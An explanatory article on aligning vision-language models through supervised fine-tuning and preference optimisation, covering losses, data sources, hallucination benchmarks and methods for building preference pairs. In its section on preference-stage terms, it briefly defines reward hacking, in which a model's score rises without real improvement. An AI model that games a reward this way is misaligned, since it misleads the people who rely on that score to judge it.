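# Combining supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations with preference optimisation to align multimodal models

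## Demonstrations, preferences and the models they train

A multimodal model handles text together with images, audio or video. Developers usually build one from existing parts, then use captioned pictures to train the parts to work together. The model can then caption an image but is poor at following instructions, so two more kinds of training follow. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers, called demonstrations. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to the same input, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better.

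People in the field call this effort alignment, meaning that the model's behaviour comes to match what its users want. The same literature, and even the same abstract, can also speak of "aligning" images with text, which means making the numbers that represent a picture fit those that represent words.

### From an image to an answer

Most of the published work concerns vision-language models, which take in images and text and output text. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) divides a typical one into an encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder converts the image into vectors (lists of numbers). The connector converts these into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. The language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Qwen-VL (2023), the language model has 7.7 billion parameters,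 the encoder 1.9 billion and the connector about 0.08 billion, under 1% of the total.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which has a very simple layout. Its encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Its language model is Vicuna, and its connector is a single matrix. One of the paper's examples pairs a photograph of people packing luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park with a question about what type of vehicle the image shows.

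The encoder cuts the photograph into square patches and computes a vector for each. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into patches 14 pixels on a side, gives 256 vectors. The connector multiplies each vector by a matrix to give it the same length as the vectors that represent words. The resulting visual tokens and the question's tokens form one sequence. From this sequence, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a stop token. If the answer is correct, it identifies a black SUV.

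Nothing in the last step forces the language model to rely on the visual tokens. The model has already learned from text which words tend to follow which, and that is often enough to produce a plausible next word. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* with a picture of a knife and a plate. They had the model complete a sentence that already mentioned the knife, and added increasing noise to the picture. At moderate noise, "fork" became more probable than "plate". They tentatively attribute this to objects often appearing together in the training data. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

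In some other layouts, the connector compresses the visual tokens into a smaller set before passing them on. Flamingo, an earlier model, feeds visual features into extra layers inside the language model, and Fuyu-8B has no separate encoder. An audio encoder can replace the vision encoder, and a generator attached to the language model can produce images or sound. The training data keeps the same basic form in all of these layouts, with each input paired with either one answer (a demonstration) or two (a preference).

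### One photograph as a demonstration and as a preference pair

A second example from Zhou and colleagues illustrates both kinds of data. The photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television on board. The demonstration consists of the photograph, the request "Describe this image" and a descriptive paragraph from the data on which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA. To make a preference pair, Zhou and colleagues kept that paragraph as the chosen answer and had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rewrite it with plausible mistakes to produce the rejected answer.

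| Detail | Demonstration, reused as the chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| First man | Standing near the middle of the boat | Sitting near the middle, fishing |
| Television | The man in the headscarf is watching it | Both men are watching it |
| Fishing poles | None | Part of the men's equipment |
| Headscarf | One man is wearing one | No mention |

SFT on the demonstration raises the probability of each token in the paragraph, given the photograph, the request and the tokens before it. Every token has equal weight, so the word "standing", which anyone can check against the photograph, counts as much as a word in the closing remark about the television's "unique touch". The demonstration doesn't mention fishing poles. The model learns to imitate one answer, and only many thousands of such examples give it any indication of which other answers would have been acceptable.

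Training on the pair makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, a comparison that no single demonstration contains. The two answers share their opening and much of their wording, so the training signal comes mostly from their differences: the poles, the man's posture, and who is watching the television.

The label still only ranks the two answers, so it would be the same if the chosen paragraph also contained a mistake, as long as the rejected one was worse. The chosen paragraph could well contain one, because the GPT-4 model that wrote LLaVA's demonstrations worked from captions and object positions and had no access to the photographs. Zhou and colleagues worry about pairs in which both answers are wrong, since a model trained on them may fail to connect the image with the right answer. The ranking also reflects unintended differences. GPT-4V's version leaves out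 the headscarf, which is not an error, but the label applies to the whole answer and does not separate that omission from the invented poles.

### Terms for the preference stage

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores for what it does. The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns probabilities to possible answers for each input, and training shifts those probabilities. The reference model is a frozen copy, and training penalises the policy for drifting from it. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) note in *RLHF-V* that the reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model the developer wants to improve, which in practice means the SFT model.

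A reward model gives each answer a single score, and developers train it on preference pairs so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built their reward model from a vision-language model by adding a layer that converts the output at the last token into one number. The policy then learns to produce answers that score well. When the comparisons come from people, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A persistent risk is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the answers don't improve by the standard it represents. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

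Preference data is on-policy when its answers come from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from people, other models or older versions of that model. Sun and colleagues had human annotators compare answers sampled from their own SFT model, which are on-policy for a policy that starts from that model. Both answers in the boat pair are off-policy, since GPT-4 wrote one and GPT-4V the other. The distinction is a matter of degree, because a fixed set of answers from the SFT model matches the policy at the first update and a little less after each later one.

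In multimodal models, a hallucination is a statement in the answer that the image, audio or video does not support. For text models, the word also covers false claims about the world. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, divide image hallucinations into three types: naming an absent object, giving a present object the wrong attribute, and stating a wrong relation between objects. The rejected boat description contains all three. The fishing poles are absent objects. The sitting man has a wrong attribute, because Bai and colleagues count actions as attributes. The claim that both men are watching the television is a wrong relation. Most studies of object hallucination do not count omissions as hallucinations.

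### From text models to image models

The sequence of demonstrations first and preferences second comes from work on text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, and named the result InstructGPT. They took over the method from earlier work on summarising and on continuing a text in a given style. Their version had three steps:

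1. Hired labellers wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The labellers ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. The team trained the fine-tuned model to score well with the reward model, on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

Most of the answers the labellers ranked came from the step 1 models and some from the step 3 models, so the comparisons covered answers fairly close to what the policy itself produced. On the team's own test prompts, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summarising, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%, an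 error close to hallucination in the multimodal sense.

InstructGPT's three training steps were applied to multimodal models within a few months of each other in 2023. In April, LLaVA applied the first, supervised fine-tuning, using 158,000 machine-written demonstrations instead of ones written by labellers. In September, Sun and colleagues added the other two, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, in LLaVA-RLHF, which they believed to be the first successful use of RLHF on a multimodal model. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers had marked which output they preferred, but Sun and colleagues asked annotators to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations given the image, and to consider helpfulness only to break a tie.

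Developers were slow to adopt preference optimisation for multimodal models. In their survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that leading models had rarely gone through a rigorous preference stage and that training typically stopped after supervised fine-tuning.

### The benchmarks

The same few tests appear in nearly every claim that preference training has worked. Several use COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled the objects.

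**CHAIR** measures how often captions mention objects that the image lacks. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) defined two rates for it, both limited to 80 COCO object types: the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and the share of sentences that contain at least one such object. Lower is better for both. If a one-sentence caption describes a woman with a phone on a bench, but the image has no bench, the caption scores one third on the first rate and counts as a sentence with a hallucinated object in the second.

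The test is still used, but now on much longer texts. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens and computes the second rate over whole captions. This rate tends to be higher for longer descriptions because they have more chances to include at least one error. The captioning systems of 2018 hallucinated in 7.4% to 17.7% of their one-sentence captions on the standard test set, while Zhou and colleagues report 66.8% for the long descriptions of LLaVA-1.5, a later LLaVA model. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated differs much less, at 12.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and 5.4% to 12.9% for the older systems.

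**Object HalBench** adapts CHAIR to detailed image descriptions. In the version Yu and colleagues used for RLHF-V, the model describes 300 COCO images in response to eight differently worded requests for detail, and ChatGPT extracts the objects from each description. The response-level rate is the share of descriptions with any hallucinated object, and the mention-level rate is the share of all object mentions that are hallucinated.

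*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) proposed **POPE**, which asks a model yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of having it describe the image. Half of the questions concern objects that are present, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. The usual set-up, as *Nullu* (2024) describes it, has six questions on each of 500 images, in three versions that differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version picks any absent object, and the popular version picks common ones. The adversarial version picks objects that often appear alongside what is in the picture, so guessing from context causes the most errors there. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses all three versions.

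**MMHal-Bench** has 96 open-ended questions, each about a different image, on topics such as counting, spatial relations and objects that are not there. Sun and colleagues wrote the questions to make an early LLaVA model hallucinate. GPT-4 grades the answers without access to the image, using a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer. In their check, GPT-4 and human graders agreed in 94% of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination. Yu and colleagues, working on RLHF-V, found these annotations too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so they had people detect them instead.

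**AMBER** combines free description with yes/no questions. It covers the existence of objects, their attributes and their relations, and scores answers against human annotations without using a language model as a judge.

**MathVista** measures how many mathematical problems a model gets right when the solution depends on a figure, such as a chart or a geometric diagram. Unlike the other benchmarks, it does not test for hallucination.

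## Fine-tuning on demonstrations: data, loss and what it leaves unsolved

To fine-tune a model on demonstrations, the developer has to collect them, decide which parts of the model to train and choose a few settings. The preference stage starts from the resulting model, so any faults in it carry over.

### The loss

Write x for the image and the request, and y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the demonstrated answer. The loss for one demonstration is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each of those tokens:

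L = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The demonstrated answer to the question about the vehicle in the car park, "Black SUV", might be three tokens: "Black", "SUV" and the stop token. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is their average, 0.34. Raising the first probability to 0.7 would reduce the loss to 0.23.

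Training pushes hardest on improbable tokens. The push on a token's raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so "Black" at 0.5 gets five times the push of the stop token at 0.9. This matters when demonstrations contain details the model could not have worked out.

The sum covers only the answer tokens, not the image, the request or any padding. *LoopVL* (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of roughly a billion parameters and averaged the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) averaged the loss within each answer, then across answers. If a batch holds a 3-token answer and a 297-token description, the short answer gets 1% of the weight under the first rule and 50% under the second.

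The image affects this loss only through the words it helps to predict. *Youtu-VL* (2026), a report from a team at Tencent, argues that training a model to predict only text therefore encourages it to discard fine visual detail. To counter this, the team had the model predict visual tokens as well as text during pre-training, with half the weight on the visual part. The model's average score on 27 benchmarks kept rising after that of a version trained to predict only text had begun to level off.

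### Where demonstrations come from

People can write demonstrations, as InstructGPT's labellers did, but developers of multimodal models mostly use human effort for the kinds of examples that other sources lack. Most of the data for *Qwen-VL* (2023) came from captions or from dialogues that a language model generated, and these rarely covered more than the content of a single image. The team added manual annotations and more generated data to cover locating objects and comparing several images. The whole set had 350,000 examples.

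Existing question-answering datasets are a cheaper source, since they already pair images with questions and answers. Sun and colleagues added some to the demonstrations for LLaVA-RLHF, and The Cauldron, a public collection, contains 50 datasets for this purpose. But many of the answers are a single word, which trains the model to be terse. A model trained on multiple-choice questions can also learn to favour a position in the list. The training data in *WOVEN* (2026) includes each multiple-choice item four times, with the options in a different order each time.

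The third source is a stronger model. The Youtu-VL team kept the images and prompts from open datasets and had a powerful vision-language model write new answers, with paragraph-length descriptions and reasoning steps. They also selected samples from their own pre-training data, using a model to score each one and a list of topics to keep the selection varied. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting millions of prompts and taking the answers from an unreleased in-house model.

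When a stronger model writes the demonstrations, they include its mistakes. The Youtu-VL team checked the science and mathematics answers they generated for pre-training against known answers. Where they had none, they asked the model the same question in several wordings and kept only the items on which its answers agreed. This removes unstable answers, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

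LoopVL's fine-tuning data shows what a recent mixture looks like. It has 16.81 billion tokens from four sources:

| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OneVision-1.5 Instruct-22M | 13 billion | 77.3% |
| OneVision Spatial-4M | 3 billion | 17.8% |
| LLaVA v1.5 Mix665K | 0.55 billion | 3.3% |
| Vision-R1-Cold | 0.26 billion | 1.5% |

Because LoopVL's loss weights every answer token equally, a source with long answers counts for more than its number of examples would suggest.

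Developers also mix in text-only examples, in proportions that vary widely, to protect the abilities the language model had before multimodal training. Text makes up a third of the fine-tuning data in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The first of STEP3-VL-10B's two fine-tuning stages uses nine text samples for every multimodal one. Among older models, mPLUG-Owl2 used 518,000 text examples out of 1.23 million, and LLaVA-1.5 used about 40,000 out of 665,000.

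### What to train, at what rate and at what length

Qwen-VL's developers froze the vision encoder during fine-tuning and trained the connector and the language model. LoopVL also uses a frozen encoder. Freezing the encoder saves computation and preserves what it learned from far more images than fine-tuning uses, but fine-tuning then can't recover detail that the encoder drops. The Youtu-VL team trained every part of the model during multimodal pre-training.

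Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer computing resources than training all of the language model's weights. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much smaller matrices. At rank 16, the setting in *WOVEN*, the two matrices used to correct a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix together contain under 2% as many numbers as the original.

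The learning rate sets the size of each update. In the Youtu-VL recipe, it rises to 2 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 5% of training, then follows a cosine curve down to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Learning rates vary more across LoRA runs. *WOVEN* uses a peak of 10⁻⁴ for three passes over the data, while *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 10⁻⁵. The connector may need a higher rate than the rest of the model. In the stage before fine-tuning, LoopVL's developers trained the connector at 10⁻⁴ and the language model at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

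Context length limits how much input and answer fit into one example, and images use it up quickly. LoopVL uses 256 to 1,024 tokens per image. The Youtu-VL team doubled the context from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for fine-tuning. Qwen3-VL's developers made one pass at 32,000 tokens and a second at 256,000, mixing long inputs such as textbooks and two-hour videos with shorter ones. If an answer doesn't fit, cutting it short trains the model to imitate an incomplete answer. LoopVL's developers removed samples with overlong answers from the data for the stage before fine-tuning.

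### Training on correct prefixes

SFT uses teacher forcing, which means the model learns to predict each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. When it generates an answer, it predicts each token from the ones it has already written.

When describing the photograph of the two men in the boat, the model might wrongly write that one of them is fishing. It then has to continue from a sentence that its demonstration never contained, and fishing poles have become a likely next topic. The demonstrations contain correct descriptions, so they do not train the model to recover from a false one.

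A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has only a 37% chance of producing 100 tokens without an error. This calculation overstates the problem, since many departures from the demonstration are harmless synonyms, but it explains why long answers are more likely to go wrong. InternVL2-8B's developers attribute its loss of accuracy when it reasons step by step to the mismatch between training, where the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, and inference, where it predicts from its own.

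The obvious remedy is to train on the model's own sampled answers. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning can do this. So can rejection sampling, which generates several answers, keeps the best and uses it as an ordinary demonstration.

### Learning to guess

The second weakness arises when the annotator can see details that the model cannot. An annotator might describe a street from the full-size photograph and note that a shop sign reads "Bakery", while the model receives a reduced copy in which the letters are blurred. Across 100 demonstrations with similar blurs, 40 signs might read "Bakery", 35 "Café" and 25 "Pharmacy".

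The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those frequencies. If the software then picks the most probable word, the model will output "bakery" every time and be wrong in 60 cases out of 100. It won't describe the sign as illegible, because no demonstration does.

More careful annotation makes this worse by adding details that the model can't make out. Demonstrations that express uncertainty would help, but to write them the annotator would have to know where the model's vision fails. Comparing the model's own answers avoids this difficulty, because an annotator can rank a wrong guess below an answer that the sign is unreadable.

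The evidence for this argument is indirect. The closest comes from Lu and colleagues, who investigated why reinforcement learning (RL) tends to generalise better than SFT to unfamiliar data. They studied GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and scores them, here by checking them against a known result. It then reinforces answers that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25, so the two correct answers get a positive weight and the other six get a smaller negative one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

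Lu and colleagues suspected that this accidental filtering explained RL's advantage, because SFT trains on every example. To test this, they had two Qwen2.5-VL models (3 and 7 billion parameters) answer each training question eight times, and called a question easy if every answer was right, hard if every answer was wrong and medium otherwise. They ran SFT on equal-sized sets of each kind. The two tasks were naming the object in ImageNet photographs and locating a described object.

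Training the 7-billion-parameter model on hard examples raised its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 78.3% to 85.3%, but lowered it from 57.3% to 43.3% on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the same objects. Examples of medium difficulty gave the same benefit on the photographs and a small gain on the renditions. Hard examples did much less harm on the locating task, where the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one of the two unfamiliar test sets.

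They then compared GRPO with SFT on the whole training set and on filtered versions of it. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. ImageNet-A has natural photographs that are unusually hard to classify, and Ref-L4 and Lisa test the locating task on unfamiliar data. The average leaves out the ordinary photographs.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Ref-L4 | Lisa | Average, unfamiliar data |
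|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all examples | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 57.6 |
| GRPO, all examples | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT, medium only | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 60.4 |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 61.1 |

The paper gives filtered SFT's average as 62.1, but the four scores average 61.1. Filtered SFT still beats GRPO, by 1.6 points instead of 2.6, and most of the lead comes from ImageNet-R. It was also three to five times faster, even counting the time spent sorting the examples. Hard examples made up 13.5% of the full set, and including just 5% of them lowered the ImageNet-R score by 3.7 points.

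Lu and colleagues also found that hard examples produced much larger updates than the others, as expected from the loss when answers are improbable. They suggest that this may encourage overfitting to noisy or ambiguous patterns. An answer that the model misses in all eight attempts could well depend on something it can't make out, as the guessing argument requires. But the image could equally be mislabelled or the category name obscure, and the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. Most of the runs used LoRA, and no model had more than 7 billion parameters. With full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model, unfiltered SFT scored only 28.4% on ImageNet-R, while GRPO and medium-only SFT both scored about 47%.

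### Why perception improves less than reasoning

Wu and colleagues asked which abilities improve when a model learns to solve visual problems step by step. They rendered Sudoku grids and graph-colouring puzzles as images and trained two models of 2 billion parameters to transcribe each image before solving the puzzle. They measured perception accuracy as the share of exact transcriptions, and reasoning accuracy by giving the model a correct transcription and checking its solution.

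SFT on 2,000 examples improved reasoning far more than perception. On Sudoku, Qwen3-VL gained 43.6 points in reasoning accuracy and 9.8 in perception accuracy, while InternVL3.5 gained 44.8 and 0.2.

The explanation lies in the averaging of the loss. The transcription took up only 2.2% of the answer's tokens in graph colouring and 2.5% in Sudoku. In graph colouring with Qwen3-VL, it contributed 1.3% of the loss. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by averaging the two parts separately and combining them with a chosen weight λ:

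L = λ · (mean loss on the transcription) + (1 − λ) · (mean loss on the reasoning)

In ordinary SFT, the transcription's weight λ equals its share of the tokens, so setting λ to 0.2 makes the transcription count about nine times as much in graph colouring. With the best of the five values tried, the share of puzzles solved from the image rose by 10.0 to 13.8 percentage points. For Qwen3-VL on graph colouring, it rose from 9.8% to 21.0%. Too much weight on the transcription held back the reasoning. A method that sets the weight automatically from the size of each part's gradient did at least as well in every case, solving between 19.0% and 25.0% of puzzles.

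When Wu and colleagues continued training the SFT models with RL, using GRPO and rewarding correct final solutions, reasoning again improved more than perception. Reweighting the tokens now hurt performance, lowering Qwen3-VL's graph-colouring score from 18.8% to between 13.2% and 17.8%. They trace the RL imbalance to the reward, which correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only at 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception. An accurate transcription gets no reward if the reasoning after it fails. Adding a reward for the transcription raised the score by 2.0 to 6.0 points in three of the four settings and lowered it by 1.6 in the fourth.

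These puzzles exaggerate the imbalance because the reasoning in the demonstrations came from a text-only model that writes at length. In ordinary outputs from vision-language models, perception accounts for 17.6% of the tokens, according to earlier work that Wu and colleagues cite. The gains were therefore smaller on realistic data. Automatic weighting in SFT added 3.3 points on HallusionBench, a test of hallucination and visual illusion, and 1.3 points on the exam-style questions of MMMU-Pro, but nothing on diagram-heavy mathematics problems.

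### Losing ability on text

Fine-tuning on images can also damage the language model's existing abilities. Most questions about images call for descriptions, whereas the language model's text training data includes writing, summarising and coding. Li, Lin and Pei (2024), in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, measured the damage on MT-Bench, a set of text-only requests that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Vicuna scored 6.57. LLaVA-1.5, which is built on Vicuna, scored 5.99, even though its training data included 40,000 text examples.

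Choosing visual data carefully may not be enough to prevent the loss of language ability. In *LinguDistill*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) continued fine-tuning a small, 460-million-parameter model on images, and its average on three text-only tests fell from 0.444 to 0.382. Restricting the data to image questions that depend heavily on language gave 0.384. The score recovered when the original language model acted as a teacher and the fine-tuned model learned to match its probabilities on the language-heavy examples. However, this model scored lower on reading documents, at 0.557 against 0.592 for ordinary fine-tuning. Every training example contained an image, so the experiment does not show how well text-only data would have worked.

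Li and colleagues tried to repair LLaVA-1.5 with preferences instead. They took 5,084 questions about images, about half of them on scientific graphs, and sampled four answers to each from the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's Gemini Pro rated every answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The team then compared four ways of using this material:

- standard SFT on answers that Gemini wrote itself
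- SteerLM, which is SFT with the desired ratings stated in the prompt
- rejection sampling, which is SFT on the model's highest-rated answer
- DPO, with the highest-rated answer as chosen and one at least two points lower as rejected

In the results, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use only text, MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench use open-ended questions about images, and MMBench uses multiple-choice questions about images. Higher scores are better on all five.

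| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5 (text only) | 6.57 | 81.4 | – | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.99 | 79.3 | 36.3 | 73.1 | 0.859 | 67.4 |
| + standard SFT | 5.01 | 50.2 | 36.5 | 63.7 | 0.850 | 65.4 |
| + SteerLM | 5.70 | 68.8 | 35.2 | 67.0 | 0.878 | 65.1 |
| + rejection sampling | 6.22 | 74.9 | 38.0 | 70.6 | 0.883 | 67.6 |
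| + DPO | 6.73 | 86.4 | 41.2 | 79.1 | 0.870 | 66.8 |

DPO raised the model's scores above Vicuna's on both text benchmarks, although every preference concerned an image. Standard SFT on Gemini's answers made the damage worse. Rejection sampling beat standard SFT on all six benchmarks, as one would expect if training on the model's own answers avoids both the mismatch and the guessing. When Lu and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, however, verified answers from a stronger model worked slightly better than the model's own correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.9% with the stronger model's answers and 53.2% with its own.

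The comparison's setup also favours DPO. Li and colleagues tuned DPO's settings on LLaVA-Bench, one of the six benchmarks, but kept LLaVA-1.5's settings for the SFT methods. The SFT runs used a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, eight times DPO's, which alone could have made the models forget more.

Li and colleagues also repeated the DPO training after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.73 with no swaps to 6.35 with a quarter of the pairs swapped, 6.26 with half and 5.99 with three quarters. They take this as evidence that Gemini's ratings were reliable. But with half the pairs swapped, the labels no longer indicate which answer is better, and the model still scored 0.27 above LLaVA-1.5. Over a third of DPO's gain therefore either did not come from Gemini's preferences or was noise in a benchmark that the team ran only once.

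## Building preference pairs for images and text

The label in a preference pair can come from people, who correct or rank the answers, or from another model. Developers can also compare each answer with a known solution, or deliberately produce a bad answer so that nobody has to judge the pair. Zhou and colleagues did the latter by having GPT-4V add fishing poles to the description of the boat. The method determines what a pair costs and how its two answers differ.

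### Correcting answers by hand

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had annotators correct answers instead of ranking them. Ranking also rewards unintended differences between answers, such as wording and style. If the annotator changes only what is wrong, the correction is nearly the only difference between the original answer and the corrected one.

The procedure has three steps:

1. The team collected 1,400 prompts and had Muffin, the model they wanted to improve, answer each one.
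2. Annotators replaced every hallucinated segment with a correct one and left the rest alone.
3. The repaired answer became the chosen one, and Muffin's original became the rejected one.

The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Wrong objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, wrong positions for 20.3% and wrong numbers for 16.5%. Since most of the text is the same in both answers, the team gave each corrected token five times the weight of an unchanged one during training. If 10 of an answer's 60 tokens are corrected, those 10 carry half of the total weight instead of a sixth.

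Human graders found a hallucination in 74.7% of Muffin's answers to 146 prompts, and in 55.5% after the full training. Fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs with short human answers, lowered the rate to 65.1% by itself, so only half of the improvement came from the preferences. VQAv2 did not reduce hallucinated objects, however. Their rate was 33.6% for Muffin, 34.3% after VQAv2 and 21.9% after the full training, which is the 34.8% reduction in the paper's abstract. The extra weight on corrected tokens contributed little, since the overall rate without it was 57.5%, a difference of about three answers.

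Muffin had about the same hallucination rate after training on 200 corrected answers as after training on 2,200 ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF. Yu and colleagues credit the corrections, but the corrected answers were also Muffin's own, while the ranked pairs came from another model. Training LLaVA on the same corrections reduced its hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms, so part of the advantage may come from using the model's own answers.

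Like demonstrations, corrections can encourage guessing if the annotator fills in a detail that the model can't make out. Deleting the detail would be safer.

### Ranking by people

For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected human rankings on a much larger scale, producing 120,000 preference pairs from 30,000 prompts. They started from more than 10 million image dialogues, grouped the images into 100 clusters by visual similarity and sampled from every cluster to keep the selection varied. The final set has about 24,000 questions on images, 4,200 on videos and 2,000 on safety.

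Three or four strong models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B, answered each question. More than 50 annotators scored the answers for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, then ranked them and explained the ranking. Four answers give up to six pairs. Tied answers would normally give no pairs, so the annotators wrote a correct answer if all were poor, or added a mistake to create a rejected answer if all were good.

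The work took two months. The 9,575 questions that call for a long answer took over eight minutes each, or more than 1,200 hours in total.

Zhang and colleagues used the pairs to train LLaVA-OneVision-7B with a modified form of DPO. The model's average rate of unsafe behaviour on their safety tests fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, and its win rate on WildVision, a test of conversation, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. Hallucination changed much less. The response-level rate fell from 44.0% to 41.7% on Object HalBench and stayed at 38.5% on MMHal-Bench. A ranking that combines faithfulness, helpfulness and ethics probably gives a weaker signal about each one.

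These answers are off-policy, and many came from models ten times the size of the one being trained. Zhang and colleagues also tried an on-policy version, with eight answers per question from LLaVA-OneVision-7B and a reward model to rank them. It worked far less well. On some difficult multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were wrong, so none could serve as the preferred answer. But the experiment changed both the source of the answers and the method of ranking them, so it does not show that off-policy answers are better.

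### Ranking by a model

According to Yin and colleagues, *Silkie* (2023) collected preferences from GPT-4V instead of people, then used DPO to train an instruction-tuned model on them. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) describe *Silkie*'s dataset, VLFeedback, as 80,000 responses from models of varying ability, rated by GPT-4V.

A model's judgements are much cheaper than people's, but their accuracy depends on the type of question. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's preferences with their annotators' on 170 pairs. The two agreed on 95% of pairs with long answers, 69% of multiple-choice pairs and 56% of pairs with short answers; random guessing would give 50%. These figures are rough because there were only ten questions of each type. Agreement may be low on short answers because they often depend on a single visual detail, and a model that misreads it has no other basis for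 choosing.

Model judges also tend to favour answers that attempt the question. One geometry problem in the MM-RLHF data leaves out information needed to find the length of a side. GPT-4o ranked a wrong solution highest, while the human annotators noticed the omission.

But human labels don't guarantee a better result. Qiu and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train one copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 samples from VLFeedback, which GPT-4V rated, and another on LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 human comparisons. On Object HalBench, the response-level hallucination rate fell from 54.7% to 49.0% with GPT-4V's ratings and rose to 58.3% with the human labels. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate rose from 57% to 65% with GPT-4V's ratings and stayed at 57% with the human labels. The two datasets contain different questions and answers, so the results don't isolate the effect of the judge.

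### Checking one claim at a time

To rank two long descriptions, a judge has to weigh an invented object in one against a wrong position in the other. In RLAIF-V, from the group behind RLHF-V, a model instead splits an answer into single claims and verifies each one separately (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*). The rejected description of the boat contains claims such as "there are two men", "one of them is fishing" and "both are watching the television". The first is true and the other two are false, so this description should lose to one with fewer false claims.

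The extra checks require more computation for each pair. Wang and colleagues measured 992.7 tokens per pair on M3CoT, a set of reasoning problems with images. Errors remain where the checking model shares the weaknesses of the model that wrote the answer. Checking claims also does not detect omissions, so an answer can be preferred because it makes few claims.

### Checking against a known answer

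Wang and colleagues built a dataset, MMPR, without any judge. It has about 2.5 million pairs from questions with a known answer and 750,000 from questions without one. InternVL2 models generated the answers in these pairs.

For a question with a known answer, the model is asked to generate several solutions, each giving its reasoning and then a clearly marked final answer. A program compares each final answer with the known one. Solutions that match can serve as chosen answers and the others as rejected ones. A solution without a clear final answer also counts as rejected, so the pairs train the model to follow the requested format as well.

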